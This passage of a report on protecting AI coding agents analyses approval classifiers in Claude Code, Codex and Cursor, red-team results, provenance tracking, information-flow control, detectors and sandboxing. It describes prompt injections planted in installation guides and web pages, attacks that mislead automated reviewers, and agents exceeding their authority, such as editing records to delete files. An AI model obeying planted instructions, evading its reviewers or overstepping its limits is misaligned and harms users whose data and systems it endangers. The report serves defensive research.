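| 93 file edits, which skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| 160 other actions, which the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
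| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

File edits made up 36.8% of all actions in the study (93 of 253). This figure is not an error rate, since 42 of those edits were authorized.

The edits mattered because the test kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the file's record instead. Auto mode allows such edits because developers can normally inspect and reverse them through version control. This is a good reason to allow edits to ordinary source code, but a weaker one when the file controls a live system. In the file-deletion tasks, auto mode failed to block 78 of 84 unauthorized actions, 49 of which were edits.

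Even without the edits, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed, about four times the rate in Anthropic's sample. Anthropic's sample came from real work in which an agent had exceeded its authority, whereas AmPermBench puts authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other and leaves the boundary unclear. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly.

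The classifier also often lacked the rule it was supposed to enforce. When Yang and colleagues later ran the same tasks, most of the unauthorized actions broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. The 81.0% rate is therefore weak evidence of how well auto mode enforces a limit that the user has stated, and better evidence of what happens when the user forgets to state one. A cautious reviewer could still have blocked such actions, particularly under Anthropic's rule that the agent's own choices are unauthorized by default.

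The classifier's decisions seemed to depend more on the size of an action than on who owned its target. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request named one target, compared with 77.6% for the broadest requests. Part of the difference came from the mix of tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive. But it fits the design, because deleting many branches looks risky by itself, while deleting one looks routine unless the reviewer has information about who owns the branch.

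Overall, auto mode helped only a little on these tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no approval checks.

### Reviewing effects instead of commands

Stating the limits more clearly would not help a reviewer that doesn't know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a project's own tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but different code in the tool.

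The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time with no approval checks and 62.7% of the time with Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use. In one case, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a compiled program. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, and the program overwrote part of the source code.

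Wu and colleagues then tested an alternative called Caper. It runs each command in an isolated container, records what changed, and gives a reviewing model a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the result if the model approves. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

| Information given to the same reviewing model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
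|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the effects that Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious reviewer could prevent most of the harm without observing anything, but it also blocked most of the harmless tools. With observation, the model could tell harmful tools from harmless ones. This is consistent with the limit that Zhang, Xia and colleagues proved for reviewers who see only the command.

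Caper can undo changes to files, but not a message that has reached another computer, so the researchers turned off outside network access. Installing software would need access to at least a package index. A malicious program could also behave well while observed and do its damage later, which the tests did not cover. The researchers designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks. On 682 tasks from other researchers, the gap was smaller but still clear, with harm in 6.7% of tasks under Caper and 14.8% under auto mode.

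### The 720-attempt test

Before making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and in response Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Anthropic reported that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

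Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attack goals such as stealing data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automated review was 5.83%.

This is a strong result, but auto mode accounts for only a small part of it. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no approval checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop. The test gives better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

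Repeating each of the 72 scenarios ten times also gives less information than 720 different attacks would. The scenarios were not a random sample of possible attacks, because Trajectory Labs had optimized them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even if they had been, zero successes would still be compatible with about 4% of such attacks working. Nobody adapted the attacks to auto mode for this test. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

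In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley writes that a security researcher later in August reported attacks that were outside the 72 scenarios and succeeded in small samples against Opus 5 in auto mode. Anthropic reportedly replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. That description is reasonable, but an attack success rate of zero is likely to suggest much stronger protection.

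### Automated approval in Codex and Cursor

Codex and Cursor both call their version Auto-review. Each lets a sandbox handle most commands and sends only some of the rest to a model.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Default | Optional | Recommended default since May 2026 |
| What the model reviews | Most actions other than reads and edits in the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits | Calls that are not on the user's list of allowed actions and do not run in the sandbox |
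| Documents and tool results | Withheld, except CLAUDE.md | Included in shortened form | The model can open files, such as a script the command runs |
| After a block | The agent tries another way; the user takes over after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | The agent tries another way; its turn ends after 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent tries another way or asks the user to approve |

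*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of automated review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of those denials. Only 3 actions led to a question for the user.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that involved running outside code or leaking data. It missed 9.8% of injections when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those cases too minor to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This rate measures how rarely it would interrupt people, not how often it was right, because users approve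 some dangerous actions.

Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it could in principle trace a package's name back to the linked page, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's testers were sometimes able to mislead the reviewer into approving a command, and the company does not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve one blocked action for a single retry. The reviewer receives that approval as evidence of what the user wants, but it can still refuse the retry.

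By contrast, Cursor's classifier can open files on the user's computer, including a script that a command would run, according to *Run Modes*. This should help it catch the hidden harm in Wu and colleagues' tasks when the code is readable, but not when it is a compiled program or a download. A malicious script could also contain text meant to persuade the classifier to approve it.

When the classifier blocks an action that the agent still considers justified, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt. Cursor reports that about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. People might read prompts this rare, but a compromised agent can also use them to ask a person to approve an action the classifier has blocked. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the feature "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", much like Anthropic's description of auto mode.

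The only direct comparison of Claude Code and Codex on ambiguous requests comes from Yang and colleagues, who also included Alibaba's Qwen Code but not Cursor. They recorded what each product's reviewer decided during the AmPermBench tasks:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
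| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each reviewer judged a different agent's actions, so the table is not a fair ranking, but none of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. Using a more capable reviewer did not solve the problem, because it still had not been given the rule it needed to enforce. With a stronger OpenAI model as its reviewer, Codex allowed 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 when the researchers reran the test with the usual model.

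When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. Some of Codex's remaining errors came from its policy rather than a lack of information. In one run, its reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorization and approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the possible damage seemed small or reversible.

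Yang and colleagues also tested whether reading tool results helps a reviewer. They had nine models judge the same actions, using a procedure based on Qwen Code's reviewer. When the limits were stated, the models missed 9% of out-of-scope actions without tool results and 2% with them. The difference was largest for commands that canceled a job by its number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because the job's owner appeared only in the output of an earlier command. Without stated limits, tool results did not reduce misses. None of these tests put planted instructions in the tool results, so they don't measure the risk of reading them.

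## Tracing an action back to the document that caused it

Without reading the documents, a reviewer cannot tell whether a package's name came from the project's own guide or from a page the guide linked to, but reading them exposes the reviewer to the same planted text that can mislead the agent. The runtime can avoid part of this problem because every page passes through it on the way to the model. It can record where each piece of text came from without understanding the text, then block an action if its source lacks the authority for it. In tests, systems that work this way stopped all or nearly all attacks, but they completed fewer tasks. They work least well when the user asks the agent to follow a document.

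### Recording an instruction chain as a graph

A provenance graph consists of items, such as a request, a page or a file, and arrows that show which items led to which others. For the installation example, the runtime could record the following:

| Item | What led to it | How the runtime knows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Nothing earlier | The user typed it |
| The installation guide | The request | The agent opened the file |
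| The linked page | The guide | The guide contains the page's address |
| A setup script on the disk | The linked page | The agent saved text from the page |
| A proposed command to run the script | The script, and whatever led the model to choose this command | Partly by inference |

The first four rows are straightforward because the runtime carries out every tool call. The last row is difficult because the model receives all the earlier text at once, and its output does not show which part the model relied on.

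*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) has the agent supply this missing information. For each argument of a tool call, such as a recipient or a file name, the agent must report which earlier text the value came from and whether it copied, derived or made up the value. Planted text could lead the agent to report a false source, so the runtime also searches the untrusted text for the value. If the agent attributes an account number to the user but that exact number appears in an email, the runtime can detect the conflict. This search would miss a value that the agent had reworded or combined from several parts.

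Tracking where values come from is also not enough. Sequeira and colleagues assume that an injected action always contains at least one value from an untrusted source. But a linked page could lead the agent to delete the project folder, whose name might come from the user's own request. Every argument would then have a trusted source, even though the decision to delete came from the page. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) handles this case by tracking the source of the decision to call a tool separately from the sources of the tool's arguments.

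*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) allows for false information in the graph. A model builds the graph from the whole run, including the agent's account of its own reasoning, which may have been manipulated. Ordinary software then compares this graph with a second graph of what the user authorized. The comparison relies on the tools the agent called and the values it gave them, and ignores the agent's explanation of where the information came from.

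Files need the same treatment as text, since an agent can save a page to disk and run it later. Weng's prototype keeps files marked when their contents came from the network, so the user sees that a command running such a file runs code from the network. If the agent wrote a harmless script itself, the prototype reuses its earlier analysis and does not prompt again. The prototype treats a program built on the user's computer as inspectable even when the build used outside packages, so a malicious dependency could go undetected.

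The graph would also have to include files that other programs write, such as the AGENTS.md file that a library created in NVIDIA's test. A runtime that recorded only the agent's own writes would have treated that file as part of the project.

### The lowest-trust rule

A record of sources helps investigators after an attack, and the runtime can also use it to prevent one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a move from logging what tools did toward controlling what may influence them. The main method is information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and passes those labels on to everything derived from it.

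An integrity label shows how far the runtime trusts a source. Costa and colleagues use two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. The same rule works with more levels. Let S(a) be the set of sources that influenced an action a, and let t(s) be the trust level of a source s. The action's own level is

t(a) = the minimum of t(s) over all s in S(a).

If r(a) is the level the action requires, the runtime allows it only when

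t(a) ≥ r(a).

Otherwise, it blocks the action or asks the user to approve it.

In the installation example, the user's request could have level 3, the project's guide level 2 and the linked page level 1. Installing a package in the project folder might require level 2. Sending a local file elsewhere might require level 3, so only the user could authorize it.

| Proposed action | Sources | Lowest level | Required level | Result |
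|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package that the project declares | Request (3), guide (2) | 2 | 2 | The action runs |
| Send a local file to an address found only on the linked page | Request (3), guide (2), linked page (1) | 1 | 3 | The runtime blocks it or asks the user |

The runtime does not need to check whether the linked page looks malicious. The page's wording makes no difference, so an attacker gains nothing by making it sound more official.

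A second kind of label protects confidential data by listing the people allowed to read it. Data derived from two files can go only to people who may read both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of the two. In the installation example, the private file's label would not include the owner of the unknown address, so this rule would also stop the transfer.

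The result depends entirely on the assigned levels. If an attacker edits the guide to tell the agent to install a malicious package, that instruction has level 2 and the agent installs the package. A planted instruction in the guide to send files would still fail, because sending files requires level 3.

### Over-labeling

After the agent reads the linked page, the page's text stays in the model's input, so a strict runtime has to treat everything the agent does next as influenced by it. If the agent then tries to install a second package that the project declares, the runtime blocks the installation because its level is 1, below the required 2. This happens even if the page had nothing to do with that package. The user would have to approve every later installation, which could cause the approval fatigue that the labels were supposed to reduce.

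Security researchers call this over-labeling "label creep". It is worse for language models than for ordinary programs, where the code determines which inputs affect an output. *GIF* (2026) explains that any token in a model's input may weakly affect any later one, so an analysis designed to rule out all influence is either far too cautious or impossible to compute. The paper proposes measuring how much information flows from a piece of text to an output, and acting only when the amount is large enough to matter.

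More specific labels can help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a browser agent that labels text by the site it came from instead of giving everything it has read a single label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems with different numbers of agents and tools and different connections between them. The design strongly affected how far labels spread and how much useful work the system lost, but no arrangement fully prevented the loss. The system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

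One way to trace an action back to a document is to estimate which text influenced the action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares a tracker called NeuroTaint with the label tracking in FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues. The table shows results for three of the paper's groups of test cases.

| Test cases | Error counted | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 where untrusted text had no real influence | False alarms | 1 | 94 |
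| 14 with several sources or overlapping topics | False alarms | 14 | 9 |
| 40 where text influenced the agent's choices indirectly | Missed influence | 3 | 23 |

NeuroTaint did much better in the two larger groups. It did worst in the group with several sources or overlapping topics, where it raised a false alarm in every case. That group had only 14 cases, but they resemble an instruction chain, in which the guide and the linked page may cover the same database.

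Removing a label by mistake can let an attack through. In tests with an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of runs. None of these misses let an attack past the integrity rule. That is encouraging, but an attacker who could test against the tracker would look for text that influences the agent without being counted, and no such text exists under strict labels.

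### CaMeL, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity

A more radical solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the pattern as a privileged model that can use tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads the data but has no tools. Three later systems build on this idea and differ mainly in when they let untrusted text affect the plan.

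CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the strictest. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else, then tracks where each value comes from as the program runs. For example, a request to pay a bill in a file becomes a program that reads the file and sends the money. Text in the file can change the amount or the payee if the rules allow it, but it cannot add a step that emails the file to someone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what tools return.

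*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL reduced successful attacks to nearly zero on AgentDojo while still completing many tasks. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software.

FIDES, developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, the runtime stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model summarize it. It can also read the text directly, but the runtime then labels the whole conversation untrusted and blocks any later action that requires trust.

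FIDES can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker control over only one bit of information, so the rules may allow the agent to act on it. For an installation, the list could contain the packages the user has already accepted. A malicious page could then make the agent choose the wrong package from the list but could not add a new one. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested, so their results don't measure how well it works.

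On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an agent without checks. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, which still succeeded because the model sometimes opened a variable containing an attack. When the runtime also enforced the rules, none succeeded. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark wrongly scored as successful attacks.

The guarantee covers direct flows of data, with exceptions. An email can still make the quarantined model produce a false or empty summary, because the rules allow untrusted text in message bodies. An observer might also learn something about private data from which tools the agent calls. Preventing this completely would mean blocking almost everything the agent could do after reading a private file.

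The next table shows the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo, with no attacks and GPT-4o as the model.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows how much over-labeling can reduce task completion. Travel is the exception because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked. Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same checks. That fairly compares two secure designs, but someone switching from an unprotected agent would notice the much larger drop from the first column to the last.

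Hiding text in variables makes agents complete fewer tasks, but the loss is smaller with better models. Costa and colleagues measured this effect by turning off FIDES's checks. FIDES then completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary agent with OpenAI's o1, and 23.7% fewer with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and current ones may handle variables better still, but they can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

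*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) discusses a case almost identical to the installation example. A user asks an agent to find a program's installation instructions and install it, and the agent finds a README in a fake repository. In the paper's system, a trusted agent plans the work and sees only an identifier for the README. It asks an untrusted agent, which has few or no permissions, to extract the instructions. Before those instructions can guide the trusted agent, the runtime shows the user the text and its source and asks whether to trust the text.

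On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks affected 81.4% of tasks with an ordinary agent and none with Prompt Flow Integrity. Some attacks failed because the trusted agent never saw the planted text. But Kim and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped whenever the system warned the user, since the user might refuse, so protection in those cases depends on how people respond. They also report no false positives, because they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a sensitive operation, even if the data is harmless.

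The share of tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 61.9%. Most of the failures that Kim and colleagues examined across four models came from mistakes in handling the hidden data, such as misusing an identifier. The system also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens. But it interrupted the user 1.5 times per task on average, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call.

### When the document supplies the plan

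All three systems work best when the user's request already contains the plan, as in "Pay the bill in this file," where the steps are clear before the agent opens the file. If the request is "Follow this guide," the agent has to read the guide to learn the steps.

Costa and colleagues ran into this problem in their banking tests, where many tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the agent opened the file, FIDES treated the conversation as untrusted and blocked most banking actions, such as scheduling a payment. They describe these failures as intended. That is right from a security point of view, since the file could have contained an attack, but the user still didn't get the payment scheduled.

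AgentDojo understates the problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts. Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn so that every task requires such a change. It has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 combinations of a task and an attack. Each task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a message on a checkout page to log in first.

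Agents using defenses that depended on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks. Sequeira and colleagues cite a 0% completion rate for CaMeL. Some filters did almost as badly because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones and removed both. Several other defenses left the helpful instructions in place but did not stop enough attacks. Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that almost all existing defenses are far from ready for real use. This may be too harsh for agents with a narrow job, such as paying invoices, but it is reasonable for an agent that sets up unfamiliar software.

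The user can solve the immediate problem by endorsing the document, which means raising its label from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues built this into Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that also takes the rules into account when it plans. In their example, an email lists ten tasks, and the user can endorse the email once at the start instead of approving each of the ten actions.

In Kolluri and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES's 75.7%. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action. These runs contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve harmless actions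 and stop injected ones.

That assumption is doubtful for installation guides. None of the 15 people who read Kao and colleagues' altered READMEs identified a planted instruction as suspicious. A user who endorses a guide has to make much the same judgment, although an explicit question about trust might make them more careful. A mistaken endorsement is also more serious than a mistake on an ordinary approval prompt, because it covers everything the agent does on the basis of that text.

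Such a mistake is especially dangerous under Prudentia's rules, which let a tool send data elsewhere if either the recipient is allowed to read the data or the agent made the decision in a trusted context. Once the user endorses a guide, the context stays trusted, so a planted instruction to send out a private file could take effect without another prompt. Costa and colleagues discuss requiring both conditions, which would stop the transfer because the recipient has no right to read the file.

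Endorsement would be safer if it gave the guide limited authority. In the earlier example with three levels, the guide's level of 2 means it can direct the agent's choice of packages but cannot make the agent send files, however carefully the user has read it. The runtime could store a hash of the text the user saw and apply the endorsement only to that exact text. It could treat the linked page as a separate document with its own level. If the page recommends a package that the project does not declare, the runtime would prompt the user to approve that package and could show where the recommendation came from.

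This compromise still lets the guide control a dangerous kind of action, because installing a package can run code. It works best with a list of acceptable packages or a sandbox, to limit the effects of a bad choice.

### Detecting changes of goal, influence and suspicious sequences

Detectors flag agent behavior that looks like an attack and allow everything else. They usually interfere less with the agent's work than strict rules do, but they make mistakes that an attacker can exploit.

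Some detectors look for a change of goal by comparing each action with the user's request. Sequeira and colleagues use a language model for this, but only when two checks that take less computation leave a case undecided. The first is a classifier that examines the provenance graph and the sequence of tool calls without reading any retrieved text. If its result is inconclusive, the second check looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier harmless runs. With the better of their two classifiers, only 3.1% of actions reached the language model.

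They tested the system on recorded runs of seven agents:

| Version and test | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, on the researchers' own benchmark | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Hand-built rules, on the same benchmark | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | About 5% | 5.7% |

These rates count whole runs rather than single actions, so a false positive means the system interrupted a harmless task at least once. The GitHub and shopping agents did worse than most, with false positive rates of 6.3% to 8.2% and false negative rates of 4.2% to 9.7%. In legitimate tasks, these agents often used values from issues or product pages, just as an agent installing software uses package names from a guide.

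The results are good for a system that leaves the agent and its tools unchanged. But the system learns what is normal from an agent's earlier runs, so it suits an agent with a fixed job better than one that follows a different guide every day. The attacks also came from existing benchmarks and had a limited set of goals, and nobody adapted them to the detector.

A second approach tests what caused an action. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one piece of the input at a time and measures how much this changes how likely the model is to choose the proposed action. In an ordinary task, the user's request should matter most. If a retrieved document matters more, the system treats this as a sign of injection and cleans the document. It runs the test only before sensitive actions, because each removal requires extra computation.

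Removing a document and checking whether the agent still takes the action is a good way to identify the source. If the agent no longer tries to send a file once the linked page is removed, the page is probably responsible. But when the user has asked the agent to follow a guide, removing the guide would also change every legitimate step. The test can show that the guide caused an action, but not whether the user wanted it to have that effect. It could also miss a cause that appears twice. If the README and the linked page both recommend the same malicious package, removing either one may change nothing.

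The method in *Sightline*, which also estimates influence, detected attacks better than every alternative tested with Qwen3-8B. With two other models, Granite and Gemma, it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 93.2% and 83.5% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% by chance. These figures measure how well the method ranks cases. The number of false alarms would depend on the threshold a developer set.

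Other detectors examine several steps together. An agent might read a password file, then compress some files, then contact a new server, and each step could be part of an ordinary installation. *ChainWatch* (2026) applies the network security principle that events which look harmless individually can reveal an attack when read in order. It criticizes three earlier defenses for agent tools because their published tests included no attacks of this kind.

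According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), ChainWatch uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to infer from a series of tool calls which of six stages an attack has reached. The method needs several calls before it can infer much, and by then the agent may have already sent the file. For this reason, another 2026 project, StepShield, scores detectors on both whether they detect harm and how early.

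The three approaches test for different things, so their error rates can't be ranked against each other. For a guide, influence testing is most useful when it helps determine which labels to keep when applying the lowest-trust rule. Goal and sequence detectors can then check the actions that the rule allows.

### Hidden text and visible instructions

An instruction can be suspicious because someone concealed it or because the user never authorized it, and these call for different checks. A runtime could detect concealed text, like the sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz, by comparing the text it extracts from a document with the text displayed on the page. It would not need to interpret the instruction. This check would produce some false alarms, because web pages contain hidden text for good reasons, such as describing images for blind readers.

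Detecting hidden text doesn't stop instructions in plain view, such as the planted README sentences that Kao and colleagues' readers missed. *AttriGuard* (2026) argues that detectors that check whether text looks like an injection are poorly suited to agents, because attackers can write their instructions as part of a normal workflow. In one of its examples, an injection with no obvious signs of an attack got past a detector built on a language model. GPT-4o's results on ReadSecBench show that such detectors can still be useful when the instruction is in the README itself.

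The location of an instruction can help show whether to trust it. Li, Wen and colleagues point out that a request to log in is more trustworthy in a shop's own interface than in a customer review. Similarly, a command in a project's guide deserves more trust than the same command in a comment below it. A runtime that labels only whole pages would treat both commands the same.

In a related approach, Sequeira and colleagues' language model checks whether a value came from the kind of content a source normally contains or from a command embedded in it. An instruction in a bill for the agent to use a different account number is suspicious because bills don't usually contain instructions for software. The researchers acknowledge that this check would not reliably catch a fake bill that looked genuine. It would also be of little use for an installation guide, where almost every legitimate step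 is a command.

For visible instructions in a guide, the remaining question is whether the user meant to give the source that much authority, and often only the user can answer it. The provenance graph can at least make the approval prompt more informative. Kim and colleagues' alerts show the untrusted text, its source and the operation that would use it. For the file transfer, the prompt could show that the address came from a page on another site and appears nowhere in the project's guide. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this information improves people's decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included more context, so the information would probably help, but many people would still approve the transfer.

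## Choosing which actions need approval and limiting the rest

A sandbox can stop a planted instruction even if it deceives the agent, the automated reviewer and the user. If a private file is not in the sandbox, the agent can't send it anywhere. Such limits also reduce the number of approval prompts, because the runtime can let an agent work freely where it can do little harm. But they can't replace every prompt, since installing software requires some of the same abilities as attacking a computer.

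### Limits on files, network access and credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires. For an agent following an installation guide, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | What it stops | What a deceived agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use only files in the project folder | Reading private documents or changing settings elsewhere on the computer | Damage the project or add malicious code to it |
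| The agent can reach only the package index and a few named sites | Sending data to an attacker's own server | Install a malicious package, or post data on a permitted site |
| The agent has no credentials, or one short-lived credential for one service | Acting through the user's other accounts | Misuse that service until the credential expires |

The network limit is the hardest to get right. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that almost any tool that makes web requests can send out stolen data, even if it only loads an image. A permitted site is therefore safe only if attackers can't read what the agent sends there. In one of his examples, a single tool server for GitHub could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests that exposed the private code.

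Limiting one tool may not stop an agent from doing the same thing with another. Willison also describes an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent. Hidden text in an online integration guide led the agent to collect credentials and code, then send them out through its browser tool. Blocking network access only for shell commands would not have prevented the leak.

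Credentials are often too broad as well. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is allowed to take there. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend checking permissions again for each request and using credentials that expire when the job ends.

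A sandbox protects everything outside it during the installation, but it doesn't make the finished software safe. A malicious package can alter the project's code inside the sandbox, and the developer may later run that code outside it with full access to the computer, so someone still has to inspect the result.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Willison advises users to avoid the combination rather than rely on filters, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets too many through.

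Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that destroys files without sending anything. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

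An installation guide from a stranger is an untrustworthy input, and installing software changes the system. The agent should therefore work without private data, for example in a new container with no credentials. Meta also allows an agent's access to change during a session. The agent could browse the internet first, then lose its outside connection before it gets access to internal systems. Cutting the connection would prevent data theft, but text from the earlier pages could still lead the agent to damage those systems, so its access to them should be read-only.

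Useful agents often need all three properties. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, searches private mail and sends replies. A coding agent on a developer's own computer usually has all three from the start. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background work where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that users may confirm actions blindly.

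This objection shows that the rules have a real drawback, but not that the combination is safe. Many tasks can also be divided. An agent installing unfamiliar software seldom needs the developer's email or production passwords, even if it needs them an hour later. The rules help least when a single task needs the whole combination, because they then depend on approvals, which people often give too easily.

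### Agents that can do less

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build agents that come closer to this:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
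|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
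| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the planning model handles only placeholders | The values behind the placeholders |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program before processing the data, as in CaMeL | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The runtime removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Text that remains in the input |

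In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection while they depended on the language models of the time. Models have become much more resistant since then, but a low failure rate is still not a guarantee.

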